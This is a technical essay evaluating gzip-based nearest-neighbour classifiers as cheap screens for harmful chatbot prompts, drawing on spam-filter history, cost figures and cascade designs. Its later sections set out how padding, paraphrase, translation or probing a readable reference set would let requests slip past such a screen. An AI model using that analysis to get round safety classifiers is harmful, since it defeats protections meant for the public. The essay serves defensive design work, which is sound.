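The argument for gzip looks strongest where guard models have the least training data. HaloGuard's developers translated their training data into 46 languages, but their smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The rate was 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the English rate as 4.3% in one place and 22.1% in another, so it is hard to say how much worse the model does in other languages. The larger model did only slightly better, flagging 60.7% and 52.6% of safe prompts in the two weakest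 groups. The breakdown has no results for African languages, although the training data covered seven.

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It confidently flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today".

gzip-kNN could easily make the same mistake. In the usual text encoding, a Bengali letter takes three bytes, which is just long enough for a back-reference. Two Bengali texts on different subjects therefore give gzip far more to match than a Bengali text and an English one. If all the Bengali examples in the reference set are violating, almost any Bengali prompt will have violating neighbours. An operator needs acceptable examples in every language, and an English reference set is nearly useless for the others.

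Getting labelled examples can be hard. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check whether their translations had kept the harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate.

*Trust the Typical* (2026) trains a detector only on safe English text to flag whatever looks unusual, so it needs no harmful examples. Its performance reportedly varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. If this holds for languages with little text online, it would remove much of gzip's advantage, but the languages tested may well be mostly large ones.

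Ahmed and colleagues' test set includes 800 Bengali prompts, all of them harmful. A classifier that flagged all Bengali text would get every one right, so these prompts can't show whether the system works in Bengali. Nobody seems to have compared gzip with a trained bag-of-words classifier on harmful text in languages like Bengali, though the bag-of-words classifier did better at classifying text by topic.

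### The missing comparison

None of Ronchetti, Ahmed and colleagues, Zaratiana and colleagues, or Rao and colleagues tested a compression-based classifier, and there still seems to be no direct comparison with gzip-kNN on a safety benchmark. The experiment would take little effort, since most of the data and programs are public.

A comparison of these classifiers should give every method the same labelled examples. Aegis 2.0 would suit this because it has official training and test splits and Ronchetti has already used it with kNNGuard. Researchers could draw 10, 50 and 500 examples per class from the training split and repeat each draw perhaps 20 times, because results from small reference sets depend heavily on which examples are chosen.

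They could then keep the voting rule and the number of neighbours fixed and change only the distance:

- NCD with gzip
- word overlap, as in Opitz's tests
- cosine distance between sentence embeddings
- cosine distance between language-model activations

Word overlap is the essential control because it shows whether the compressor adds anything. The comparison should also include a per-class compression model and two logistic regressions, one on TF-IDF counts and one on embeddings, all given the same examples. This would separate the effect of the distance from that of the nearest-neighbour rule.

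Researchers should set every method's threshold in the same way, for instance by allowing 1% false positives on a separate set of acceptable prompts. They would then keep that threshold fixed and measure recall and false positives on Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and XSTest. ToxicChat's test set has about 4,700 non-toxic prompts, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 47 false alarms, enough to measure. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to measure a rate that low, but they contain alarming words, so they would show whether gzip flags a prompt for its vocabulary alone.

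Goehausen and Sousa score their detector twice, once with a random split and once with a split that keeps similar prompts on the same side. Scoring gzip-kNN both ways would show how much of its recall comes from matching variants of prompts it has stored.

I suspect gzip would perform about as well as word overlap and worse than sentence embeddings, except on attacks that reuse a long template. The order could easily be different with 10 examples per class, which is the case an operator facing a new kind of abuse would care about most.

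## Cost and false alarms when violations are rare

gzip-kNN needs no training, but for every new text it has to run the compressor once per example in the reference set. Whether it is cheap, as the fourth premise requires, therefore depends on how many examples the operator keeps. The fifth premise is that its errors are tolerable when violations are rare, and this depends mainly on the false positive rate.

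### Eighty microseconds a pair

Opitz timed gzip-kNN on an Intel i5 laptop. With 100 examples for each of the four topics in AG News, the program took 244.9 seconds to classify the 7,600 test items. It made about 3 million comparisons (7,600 × 400), so each one took roughly 80 microseconds.

At that speed, comparing one text with 10,000 reference examples takes 0.8 seconds. Screening a million texts a day would take about 800,000 seconds of computing, which would occupy about nine laptop cores around the clock, assuming that Opitz's program used one core. The operator would need more cores to avoid a queue during the busiest hours.

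The time a compression-based classifier takes grows almost in proportion to the size of its reference set. In Opitz's test on the tone of tweets, 200 times as many examples took about 220 times as long. A trained bag-of-words classifier took almost no time however many examples there were, because after training it keeps only its word weights.

Long texts also slow gzip-kNN down. An AG News item averages 236 characters, but a prompt with a pasted document might have 30,000, and the program compresses the whole prompt again for each example. If compression time is proportional to length, each comparison would take about 5 milliseconds, so even 400 examples would take two seconds per prompt.

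### Other classifiers on ordinary processors

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained several small classifiers to recognise harmful prompts and timed them on a six-core desktop processor. The table also includes timings from other machines. Majhi and colleagues ran the support vector machine on a server, and Hurwitz and colleagues ran the per-class compression models on an Apple M1 Max. The slowest encoder timing comes from *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts of about 500 tokens. The gzip-kNN times are derived from Opitz's measurements, and the time for 10,000 examples is extrapolated.

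| Classifier | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word and character counts | 1.1 |
| Per-class compression models, 120,000 examples | 1.2 |
| gzip-kNN, 20 examples | 1.3 |
| Linear support vector machine on word counts | 3.4 |
| MiniLM, 22 million parameters | 7.6 |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 24.5 |
| gzip-kNN, 400 examples | 32 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 128 |
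| Encoder with 270 million parameters | 780 |
| gzip-kNN, 10,000 examples | 806 |

The machines and texts differ, so only large differences in timing mean much. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar time for word counting (1.2 milliseconds on a single thread) and 132 milliseconds for an encoder on eight threads.

On these figures, gzip-kNN with about 14 examples is as fast as logistic regression. With about 95 examples it takes as long as MiniLM, and with about 300 as long as DistilBERT, both of which are small pretrained networks.

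Majhi and colleagues calculated costs from running time, using Amazon's cloud prices from December 2025. Their support vector machine cost $0.17 per million requests, while fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2B, running on a GPU, cost $7.68 and $13.54. At their hourly price for a machine without a GPU, gzip-kNN would cost about $1.80 per million texts with 400 examples and $45 with 10,000, which is more than either GPU model. This calculation assumes the machine processes one text at a time, so an operator who kept every core busy would pay less.

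### Ways to save time

The 2023 code compressed each reference text again for every new text. Storing each reference text's compressed length removes one of the two compressions per pair. The other compression runs on both texts joined together, about twice as many characters, so storing the lengths probably reduces the compression work by closer to a third than a half.

Meyers and colleagues report cutting the run time by about half, mainly by computing the distance between each pair of texts in one order instead of both. This helps when a program compares the reference texts with one another, for example to choose k, but it doesn't speed up screening, where the program already compares a new text with each reference text only once.

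Hurwitz and colleagues point out another repeated computation. If the new text comes first in each pair, the compressor always reaches the end of that text in the same state. A program could save this state and continue from it with each example, which would help most with long prompts. Another option, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, stores the set of character strings that a compressor would collect from each text and measures how much two sets overlap, so the program processes each text once instead of once per pair.

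Per-class compression models save far more time. They took 1.22 milliseconds per item with all 120,000 AG News training texts, whereas gzip-kNN at 80 microseconds a pair would take nearly ten seconds. The per-class models ran on an M1 Max, which is faster than Opitz's chip, but that can explain only a small part of the 8,000-fold difference. Per-class models are probably the better choice for an operator who wants to use a compressor with thousands of examples, because they are about as fast as word counting.

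Shortening the prompt also saves time, but it can remove evidence of a violation. Liu and colleagues cut long prompts to about 512 tokens by keeping the highest-scoring sentences. Their classifier then identified the subject of 61.2% of prompts, up from 53.1%, but detected 56.6% of the planted jailbreak attempts, down from 70.8%.

### A million texts with a thousand violations

Suppose an operator receives a million texts a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate policy. A screen with 90% recall catches 900. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 99,900 of the 999,000 acceptable texts. Its precision is therefore 900 out of 100,800, or 0.9%.

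Lowering the false positive rate to 1% reduces the false alarms to 9,990. Precision rises to about 8%, if recall stays at 90%, so eleven of every twelve flags are still wrong. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate p:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)p)

The table shows precision at 90% recall. The 2% column matches the share of jailbreaks in ToxicChat, and the 50% column matches a balanced test set.

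| False positive rate | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | 47% |

A false positive rate of 10% is a fair assumption for gzip-kNN. Its best accuracy at telling ChatGPT's answers from people's was 89%, which implies a false positive rate of about 11% if its error rate was the same for both classes. The same reasoning gives a false positive rate of about a third on the hope-speech tweets.

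If the operator blocks whatever the screen flags, a 10% false-positive rate means refusing one in ten legitimate requests. Human review isn't realistic either. At 30 seconds per text, reviewing 100,800 flags a day would take 840 hours, or about 105 people working eight-hour days. At a 1% rate, it would still take about 11 people.

### Why test scores look better than this

The screen in the worked example would be 90% accurate on a balanced test set, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the operator's own traffic, because violations make up only 0.1% of it.

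When a test set contains even more violations, precision barely reflects false alarms. Majhi and colleagues measured a precision of 98.7% for Mamba-130M, a GPU network, on unfamiliar attacks, but 97% of the test prompts were attacks. Their figures imply that the network flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

About 90% of the prompts in Cruz Filho and colleagues' test set were harmful. DistilBERT's precision on this set was 98.6%, even though it flagged 10.3% of the harmless prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 0.7%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers favoured harmless prompts that resemble violations, and ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. Their word-count classifier flagged 25.2% of the same harmless prompts, and a gzip classifier would probably also flag many of them.

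Small tests can't measure a low false positive rate. Meyers and colleagues discarded examples of the larger class until the classes were balanced, then measured accuracy on 200 held-back samples. With about 100 acceptable samples, one false alarm is a rate of 1%. An operator would need to test about 3,000 acceptable texts without a false alarm to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%. Even in a test of 5,000 conversations, the 0.38-point rise in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports for Anthropic's earlier system represents about 19 extra refusals.

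### Turning votes and distances into a threshold

An operator can make gzip-kNN stricter or more lenient, without changing the examples, by changing how many of a text's nearest neighbours must be violating before the screen flags it. With 11 neighbours, the requirement could be as low as two or as high as all 11. Lowering it raises recall but also produces more false alarms. This adjustment is coarse, especially with few neighbours. With three, there are only three useful settings, and perhaps none of them gives a false positive rate near the operator's target.

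A cutoff on distance allows finer adjustment. The screen flags a text if its NCD to the nearest violating example is below, say, 0.6. A very low cutoff catches little more than near-copies. But one cutoff doesn't suit texts of all lengths, because NCD depends on length.

The screen may work better if it subtracts the NCD to the nearest violating example from the NCD to the nearest acceptable one. Plain one-neighbour classification flags a text whenever this difference is above zero. Requiring a difference of at least 0.05 would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall somewhat.

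For per-class models, the score is how many fewer bits the violating model uses to encode the text than the acceptable model. With an ideal code, each bit doubles the odds that the text is violating. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds start at 1 to 999, so it takes about ten bits to reach even odds. Choosing whichever model gives the shorter result amounts to assuming that half of all texts are violating. gzip is far from an ideal code, so the operator has to find by testing how many bits to require before flagging a text.

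To set any of these thresholds, the operator can score several thousand recent acceptable texts and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. Tuning on harmful texts alone would favour flagging more and more text, so Cruz Filho and colleagues, whose tuning data contained only harmful prompts, left their thresholds at the default. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of both error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on text unrelated to cyberattacks.

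Adding acceptable examples to the reference set should also reduce false alarms, but each one adds about 80 microseconds to the time gzip-kNN takes to screen each text. The fourth and fifth premises are therefore in tension for this method.

### When a cascade pays

For a cascade, let c1 be the cost of screening one text, c2 the cost of the better classifier behind the screen, and f the share of texts that the screen flags. The average cost per text is c1 + f·c2. Sending everything straight to the better classifier costs c2, so the cascade saves money only if:

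c1 < (1 − f)·c2

In the worked example with a 10% false positive rate, the screen passes 10.1% of the traffic to the better classifier (f = 10.1%), so it saves money as long as it costs less than about 90% as much as that classifier. That many false alarms would be disastrous if the screen blocked text itself, but here they only give the better classifier more text to check.

At Majhi and colleagues' prices, a cascade that starts with gzip-kNN and uses Gemma-2B as the better classifier would cost about $3.20 per million texts with 400 examples, compared with $13.54 for Gemma-2B alone. The cascade would stop saving money if gzip-kNN used about 2,700 examples. With a support vector machine that flagged the same share of texts in place of gzip-kNN, the cascade would cost about $1.50. To justify its higher cost, gzip-kNN would have to catch more violations or flag fewer acceptable texts.

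Suppose the better classifier clears 99% of the false alarms and recognises 95% of the violations it receives. Then 999 false alarms and 855 violations remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Improving this classifier could not raise recall above 90%, because it never receives the 100 violations that the screen missed. The hope-speech result suggests that gzip-kNN might miss a third of violations, which would limit the cascade's recall to 67%.

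Majhi and colleagues' cascade shows how low this limit can be. A list of patterns checks each prompt first. A classifier that combines many decision trees then scores the undecided prompts and passes only those within 0.15 of the midpoint to the Mamba network. The first two stages missed 2,307 of 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. The network recovered only 397 of these, because the tree classifier had confidently classified most of the others as harmless. When run on every prompt, the network caught 97.5% of the attacks but also raised the many false alarms described above.

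On familiar attacks, the list of patterns shortened the average time from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, because nothing checked its decisions.

gzip-kNN could easily make the same confident mistakes. If an attack has new wording, all its nearest neighbours may be acceptable texts, which looks like a unanimous verdict. The operator could also escalate any text that has no close neighbour, but this would send on many harmless texts about subjects missing from the reference set.

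### Cascades at Anthropic and Google

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two cascades that protect Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one, a small language model checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger classifier that costs three times as much to run. The researchers set the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing, and relied on the larger classifier to keep refusals low.

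With c1 at a third of c2 and f at 0.1, the average cost is 0.43·c2. The small model that runs the first check accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Eliminating the larger classifier's cost would save only the other 23%, so the best way to cut costs further is to make the first check cheaper.

Their production system replaces the small model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. The table compares the systems, with the earlier design's compute set at 100.

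| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8, which is a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier accounts for a factor of three.

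The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. This is close to the 0.9% precision in the worked example. A first check can be useful even if almost everything it flags is harmless, as long as it uses very little compute and misses few harmful exchanges.

Kramár and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack prompts. It accepts prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends the rest to a large language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Because it flags high-scoring prompts without using the language model, it can catch attacks that the model would have missed, but attacks with low scores get no further check.

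A business that rents its model can't use these probes and needs a separate first check, but that check can sort texts by topic instead of judging violations. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's safeguards for biology start with a fast classifier that only determines whether a text is about biology. Topic sorting is the task that suits gzip-kNN best. The cascade then sends on every harmless biology question too, so f is roughly the share of traffic about biology, and texts on other subjects need almost no further computation. But a word-count classifier can do this job in about a millisecond, and it has been at least as accurate as gzip-kNN in most of the topic tests.

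## Spam filters built on compression

The sixth premise is that a screen keeps working when authors change their wording. Spam is the closest precedent, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, which then have to adapt. *Using gzip As A Spam Filter* (captainclever, 2003) pointed readers of the technology site Slashdot to an article on detecting spam with gzip. By 2006 researchers had tested two kinds of compression filter, one using nearest neighbours and the other using per-class models.

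### Nearest neighbours for email

Delany and Bridge (2006), in *Textual case-based reasoning for spam filtering*, modified ECUE, a filter that compares each new email with stored, labelled emails by features such as words. They replaced the feature comparison with a distance based on compressed length and tried gzip as one of the compressors. The gzip version was essentially the gzip-kNN method that Jiang and colleagues compared with BERT 17 years later.

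The compression version was more accurate than the one with word features. The compressors PPM and gzip were about equally accurate, but both took much longer than word features to classify an email.

Cunningham and Delany cite this result in their tutorial as evidence that gzip is effective for text. Opitz's tests on topics are less encouraging, since simple word overlap did slightly better than gzip with the same nearest-neighbour rule. The results may differ partly because gzip was compared with different methods. ECUE compared emails on a limited set of features chosen in advance, whereas Opitz's word-overlap method used every word of four letters or more. Spam also contains web addresses and disguised words, which a list of ordinary words captures poorly.

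Delany and Bridge's filter blocked an email only if all k nearest neighbours were spam. It required a unanimous vote because losing a job offer does more damage than receiving an advertisement. The table shows how much the voting rule can matter with three neighbours, assuming each has a 90% chance of having the right label, independently of the other two.

| Spam neighbours needed to block | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam caught |
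|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All 3 | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Real neighbours are not independent. A legitimate email that resembles one advertisement probably resembles several, so unanimity will prevent fewer false alarms than the table suggests, though it will still prevent some. A screen that blocks texts by itself needs something close to the last row, while the first row might suit a cascade.

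### Keeping the reference set up to date

A random split between training and test mail hides concept drift, because the filter trains on spam that arrived after some of the test mail. In later tests, Delany and Bridge avoided this by giving the filter 1,000 labelled emails to start with and then testing it on two streams of mail in date order, each about a year long.

The simplest way to adapt the filter was to add every email it misclassified to the reference set, with the correct label. This reduced errors a great deal, which makes sense for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The first message of a new spam campaign may get through, but it then becomes a very close neighbour of the rest. With a unanimous vote the filter takes a little longer to adapt, because it blocks a message only when all k of its nearest neighbours are spam.

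The reference set grew by more than 30% as a result. At the 80 microseconds per comparison measured on short news items, 300 extra examples would add 24 milliseconds to every check. Emails are often longer than news items, so the added time could be longer too. At that rate of growth, the reference set would double in a little over three years.

To keep the size constant, the filter has to delete an old example whenever it stores a new one. Delany and Bridge compared two policies for storing examples and two for deleting them. One deletion policy was a form of instance selection, which keeps some examples and drops others, such as the oldest. The other was a form of instance weighting, which scores examples, for instance by how often they have helped to label a text correctly. All the policies worked about equally well, so an operator could start with whichever is easiest to program, though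 deleting the oldest examples is risky if an old attack comes back.

A filter that uses word features adapts less easily. It picks in advance the features that best separate spam from other mail, so they don't include the name of a product that spammers only start to advertise later. Storing an email that contains the name doesn't help much, because the filter ignores the name when it compares emails. The operator has to choose new features from time to time and rebuild the stored examples. A gzip filter compares all the characters of an email, so it can make full use of a new example at once. In the date-ordered tests, the compression filter had lower error rates than its word-feature equivalent.

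This advantage has shrunk since 2007, because an operator can now refit a linear word-count classifier every night with a fresh vocabulary. The tests compared two nearest-neighbour filters, so they don't show whether gzip would beat a regularly retrained word-count classifier.

Operators can also prune the reference set to reduce gzip-kNN's running time, its main weakness. Delany and Bridge used competence-based editing, which removes redundant examples and noisy ones, such as those with wrong or misleading labels. It removed more examples under the compression distance than under word features, without a significant change in accuracy.

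### One model of spam and one of legitimate mail

*Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) describes the other design, which trains one PPM model on spam and another on legitimate mail.

Each model predicts a character from up to six characters before it. Suppose the spam examples contain a certain six-character context ten times, followed nine times by "a" and once by "@". The version of PPM that Bratko used subtracts half an occurrence from each count, so "a" gets a probability of 8.5/10 and "@" gets 0.5/10. The remaining 1/10 is for characters that have never followed this context. The model divides it among them using counts of what followed the last five characters, then the last four, and so on. Encoding an "a" in this position takes about 0.2 bits, and encoding an "@" takes about 4.3.

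The filter was part of a 2005 comparison at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search and filtering software. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) reports that 17 organisations submitted 53 filters to classify 318,482 messages from four collections. The purpose was to run controlled experiments rather than pick a winner, but Cormack singled out compression models as particularly worthy of further work.

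The filter processed the messages in chronological order and received the correct label after each one, so it could update itself before the next. The main error measure was one minus AUROC, which is how often the filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. The table gives this measure and the share of spam missed at two false positive rates, all in percent, for some of the best filters.

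| Filter | Pairs in the wrong order | Spam missed at 0.1% false positives | Spam missed at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPM | 0.051 | 3.78 | 19.81 |
| CRM114 | 0.115 | 3.46 | 29.30 |
| DBACL | 0.132 | 6.75 | 25.84 |
| SpamBayes | 0.172 | 9.10 | 77.77 |
| IBM's SpamGuru | 1.008 | 4.36 | 40.67 |

PPM wrongly ranked about one in 2,000 pairs of spam and legitimate messages, less than half the next filter's rate. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, CRM114 missed slightly less spam than PPM. An operator cares about the error rates at one threshold, and the filter with the best overall ranking may not make the fewest errors there.

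Later experiments show the same thing more clearly. They added a second compressor, DMC, which reads a message bit by bit, and compared both with six open-source filters on three collections. One consisted of mail to employees of the energy company Enron, with about 50,000 spam messages added. The second was eight months of one person's mail, and the third came from the mailing list of the developers of SpamAssassin, a popular filter. These are the percentages of spam missed at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

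| Filter | Enron mail with added spam | One person's mail | Developers' mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 1.2 | 5.1 | 48.9 |
| PPM | 1.8 | 9.7 | 38.7 |
| SpamAssassin | 2.6 | 6.2 | 24.8 |
| SpamProbe | 2.8 | 15.5 | 74.4 |
| Bogofilter | 3.4 | 3.9 | 57.7 |
| CRM114 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 57.8 |
| DBACL | 5.2 | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| SpamBayes | 6.9 | 6.5 | 92.7 |

The compression models do best on the first collection but not on the other two. Part of their lead there may be due to how the collection was made, because its spam and legitimate mail came from different places, although the organisers altered the spam to look as if it had been sent to Enron's staff. SpamAssassin used its hand-written rules on the developers' list but not on the other two collections. That list has only about 6,000 messages, so a 0.1% false positive rate is a handful of emails, and the exact figures are unreliable.

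The compressors did better on the overall ranking measure. DMC beat all six open-source filters on every collection and PPM beat them on two, although the lead on the developers' list was small enough to be due to chance.

A compression model can stay fixed while it processes a new message, or keep learning from that message. If a message repeats an odd phrase ten times, a fixed model counts the phrase as evidence ten times, but a model that keeps learning assigns the later copies a high probability under either class, so they add little evidence. Letting PPM keep learning cut its ranking errors on the developers' list from 0.35% to 0.15%. gzip does something similar automatically, since it can replace a repeated phrase with a reference to the first copy in the same message.

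*Data Compression Models*, a short description of DMC from the University of Waterloo, says the reasons these models work so well on spam are "not completely understood". It gives one likely strength, that DMC makes no prior assumptions about language or how the data is encoded.

### Disguised words

Bratko cites a count of more than a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) readable spellings of "viagra". A word-based filter treats "viagra" and "v1agra" as unrelated words, so what it learns about the first does not apply to the second. A spammer can invent a new spelling as soon as the filter has learned the old one.

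A character model loses much less. If the training text contains only the spelling "viagra", PPM gives the "1" in "v1agra" a low probability and needs many bits to encode it. The "1" stays in the context for the next six characters, but the model can fall back on shorter contexts that don't include it. It can predict the final "a" from "agr", and a few characters later it has recovered completely.

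gzip also recovers, in a cruder way. If a stored spam message contains "buy viagra now", gzip can encode those 14 characters in a new message with one back-reference. With "v1agra" it needs one back-reference for "buy v", the literal character "1", and another back-reference for "agra now". The change costs around three or four bytes, and most of the similarity survives. Putting a full stop after each letter does more damage, because "v.i.a.g.r.a" has no run of three characters in common with "viagra". Once such a message is in the reference set, however, the dotted spelling is a long string that almost never occurs in legitimate mail. The disguise then makes the next copy easier to catch.

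Bratko goes further and argues that any disguise "only makes it easier" for the filter to recognise spam. That is true of a disguise that many messages share, but less obviously true when each message has its own. One experiment tested this harder case by replacing characters at random throughout the developers' mailing list. When each character has a 20% chance of being replaced, only 26% of six-letter words stay intact and the text is almost illegible. PPM and DMC still worked fairly well at this level. Their lead over Bogofilter, which works with words, was largest when the researchers removed all the headers except the subject line, so that the filters had to rely on the distorted text.

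gzip was not part of the experiment and would probably have suffered more. It can only use runs of at least three characters, and such a run has to survive in both the new message and the stored one. At 20% noise the chance of that is again 26%. PPM can still learn something from one or two characters, and it combines the evidence from all the training mail, while gzip-kNN has to find its matches in a single stored email.

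Compression models have advantages besides resistance to misspelling. Two of the other test collections replace every word with a number for privacy and have no punctuation or headers, so there are no disguised spellings to detect. PPM and DMC still beat nearly all the other methods on these collections, with a linear support vector machine close behind on one. This is probably because compression models model each word in the context of the words before it, so they capture whole phrases that a bag-of-words classifier ignores.

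Random noise is also a weak test of a compression-based filter. A spammer who knew that the filter used compression could leave the sales pitch unchanged and add several paragraphs of ordinary correspondence, which the model of legitimate mail would compress well. The spam experiments could not show how spammers would respond to compression filters, because no publicly available filter used the technique in 2006.

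### Text messages and filters on the user's own device

A text message contains much less text for a filter to use than an email, which makes it closer to a chatbot prompt. Cormack, Gómez Hidalgo and Puertas Sanz (2007), in *Spam filtering for short messages*, tested bag-of-words filters and compression models on short texts from phones, blogs and email. The bag-of-words filters improved substantially with different features, while the compression models did quite well unchanged. Those compression models were per-class models, so the result doesn't remove the doubts about NCD on very short texts.

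Meyers and colleagues returned to spam in March 2026 with NCD. They used a public collection of text messages, the Truthseeker tweets, and two sets of network and system records in which the task was to detect attacks. Each of these records is a row of numbers and categories. They turned each row into a string, including brackets and commas, and compressed it like any other text.

Their main change was to use NCD in kernel methods, which are classifiers that work with similarities between pairs of examples. For a distance d between two texts, the similarity is:

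k = exp(−d²/λ)

The number λ controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. With λ = 0.1, a pair at an NCD of 0.3 has a similarity of 0.41, and a pair at 0.9 has 0.0003. A support vector machine then learns a weight for each stored example and adds up the weighted similarities to the new text. A misleading example can get a low weight, whereas in plain kNN each of the nearest examples gets an equal vote. Hurwitz and colleagues mention a related method from malware detection, which measures the NCD from each file to a random selection of reference files and passes the distances to a decision tree.

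The kernel versions usually beat plain kNN, but with only 200 test samples the margin of error is wide. If a classifier gets 90% of them right, the 95% interval is about four percentage points either way. The classes are also balanced, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers work when violations are rare. Meyers and colleagues compared NCD with other string distances, such as the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, but not with a bag-of-words classifier, so it's still unclear whether a compressor is the best choice among methods that need little compute.

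The training sets were small to protect privacy. Regulators and platforms have discussed scanning people's devices for illegal or offensive content. Meyers and colleagues argue that attackers may be able to extract private training data from a large central model, or feed it bad examples so that it flags other people's innocent messages. They propose a classifier that learns on a phone or laptop from one user's data and never sends that data anywhere.

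The proposal works for spam because the filter protects the device's owner from other people. A screen for misuse of an AI model has to work against the person typing, who can switch it off if it runs on their device. They can also read its reference set, since a nearest-neighbour classifier has to keep its examples, and privately test new wordings until one gets through. Most chatbots run on the operator's servers, so the operator receives the prompts anyway. A filter on the device makes more sense for other jobs, such as hiding abusive messages from a user who doesn't want to see them.

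### Mass mail and one-off requests

Spam is profitable only in bulk, so a spammer sends the same message, perhaps with small variations, to a huge number of people. Each example that a filter stores can therefore catch many later copies. Other kinds of fraud also reuse material. *PhishSim* (2022) applied NCD to phishing websites, which imitate the sites of banks and other companies to steal passwords.

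Some AI traffic has this pattern, including copied jailbreak prompts, and one customer may use a program to send the same forbidden request thousands of times. The spam results are encouraging for such traffic, and the same upkeep should work, which means storing what the screen missed, removing old examples, and testing on text in date order. But a person who wants instructions for one poison may write a request in their own words and send it only once. Storing that request helps only if someone else later uses similar wording.

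Spam filters also get more feedback about what they miss than a chatbot screen does. People notice spam in their inbox and many of them report it, and in the TREC tests the filter learned the correct label after every message. A user who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no reason to complain. The operator has to find missed violations another way, such as having a better classifier check a random sample of the texts the screen passed. Without that, the reference set would grow mainly from false alarms, and the gain that Delany and Bridge found from storing errors would be much smaller. Relying on user reports also lets attackers plant examples. A unanimous vote gives some protection, because an attacker would need k planted texts close to the target instead of one.

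Spammers usually get less feedback than chatbot users. A spammer can't easily tell whether a message went to a junk folder or just got no answer, while a chatbot user sees a refusal within seconds and knows to try another wording.

Spam was also common in these tests, at 36% of the TREC messages, so false alarms reduced precision far less than they would where violations are rare. The legitimate mail of one person or mailing list has recurring names and subjects that a compressor can learn, and it varies less than the acceptable requests to a general chatbot.

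To find out how far the spam precedent applies, an operator could sort a year of confirmed violations by date and measure the NCD from each one to the nearest earlier violation. If most have a close match, a filter like Delany and Bridge's might catch a large share of them. The sample should include violations that were found by means other than their wording, because a sample compiled with a word filter would make violations look more alike than they are.

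## Copied, edited and rephrased text

People who reuse a violating text may copy it exactly, change a few characters, or rephrase all of it. The more a change breaks up the character strings shared with the original, the worse gzip-kNN performs, whether or not the meaning stays the same.

### From an exact copy to a translation

Suppose the reference set holds a violating text of 400 characters, which gzip compresses to 250 bytes, excluding its wrapper. For an altered version of about the same length, the NCD is roughly the number of extra bytes gzip needs to encode it after the original, divided by 250.

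An exact copy needs two back-references, because each can cover at most 258 characters. Together they take about six bytes, so the NCD is 6/250, or about 0.02.

Each changed character in the middle of a match costs about four bytes. For e changes spread through the text:

NCD ≈ (6 + 4e)/250

Changing eight characters, or 2% of the text, gives an NCD of 0.15, and changing 40 gives 0.66. With many more changes, most of the unchanged strings are too short for gzip to use.

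Added text raises the NCD even if the stored text stays intact. If the rest of the message compresses to U bytes:

NCD ≈ (U + 6)/(U + 250)

The NCD is 0.51 when the added text compresses to the same size as the stored text, and 0.90 with nine times as much.

| Change to the stored text | What the two versions share | Rough NCD | Likely effect on the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 0.02 | The stored text comes first |
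| Three fields of ten characters replaced | Everything else | 0.18 | The stored text comes first |
| 2% of characters changed | Long strings | 0.15 | The stored text comes first |
| 10% of characters changed | Strings of about nine characters | 0.66 | The stored text probably comes first, by less |
| Nine times as much unrelated text added | The whole stored text | 0.90 | Texts like the added material may come first |
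| Full paraphrase | Names, numbers and chance matches | 0.9 or more | Stock phrases decide |
| Translation | Names, numbers and links | Near 1 | Other texts in the new language come first |

Unrelated English texts share common words and word endings, so their NCD is usually a little below 1. An NCD of 0.90 therefore hardly distinguishes a text from the rest of the reference set.

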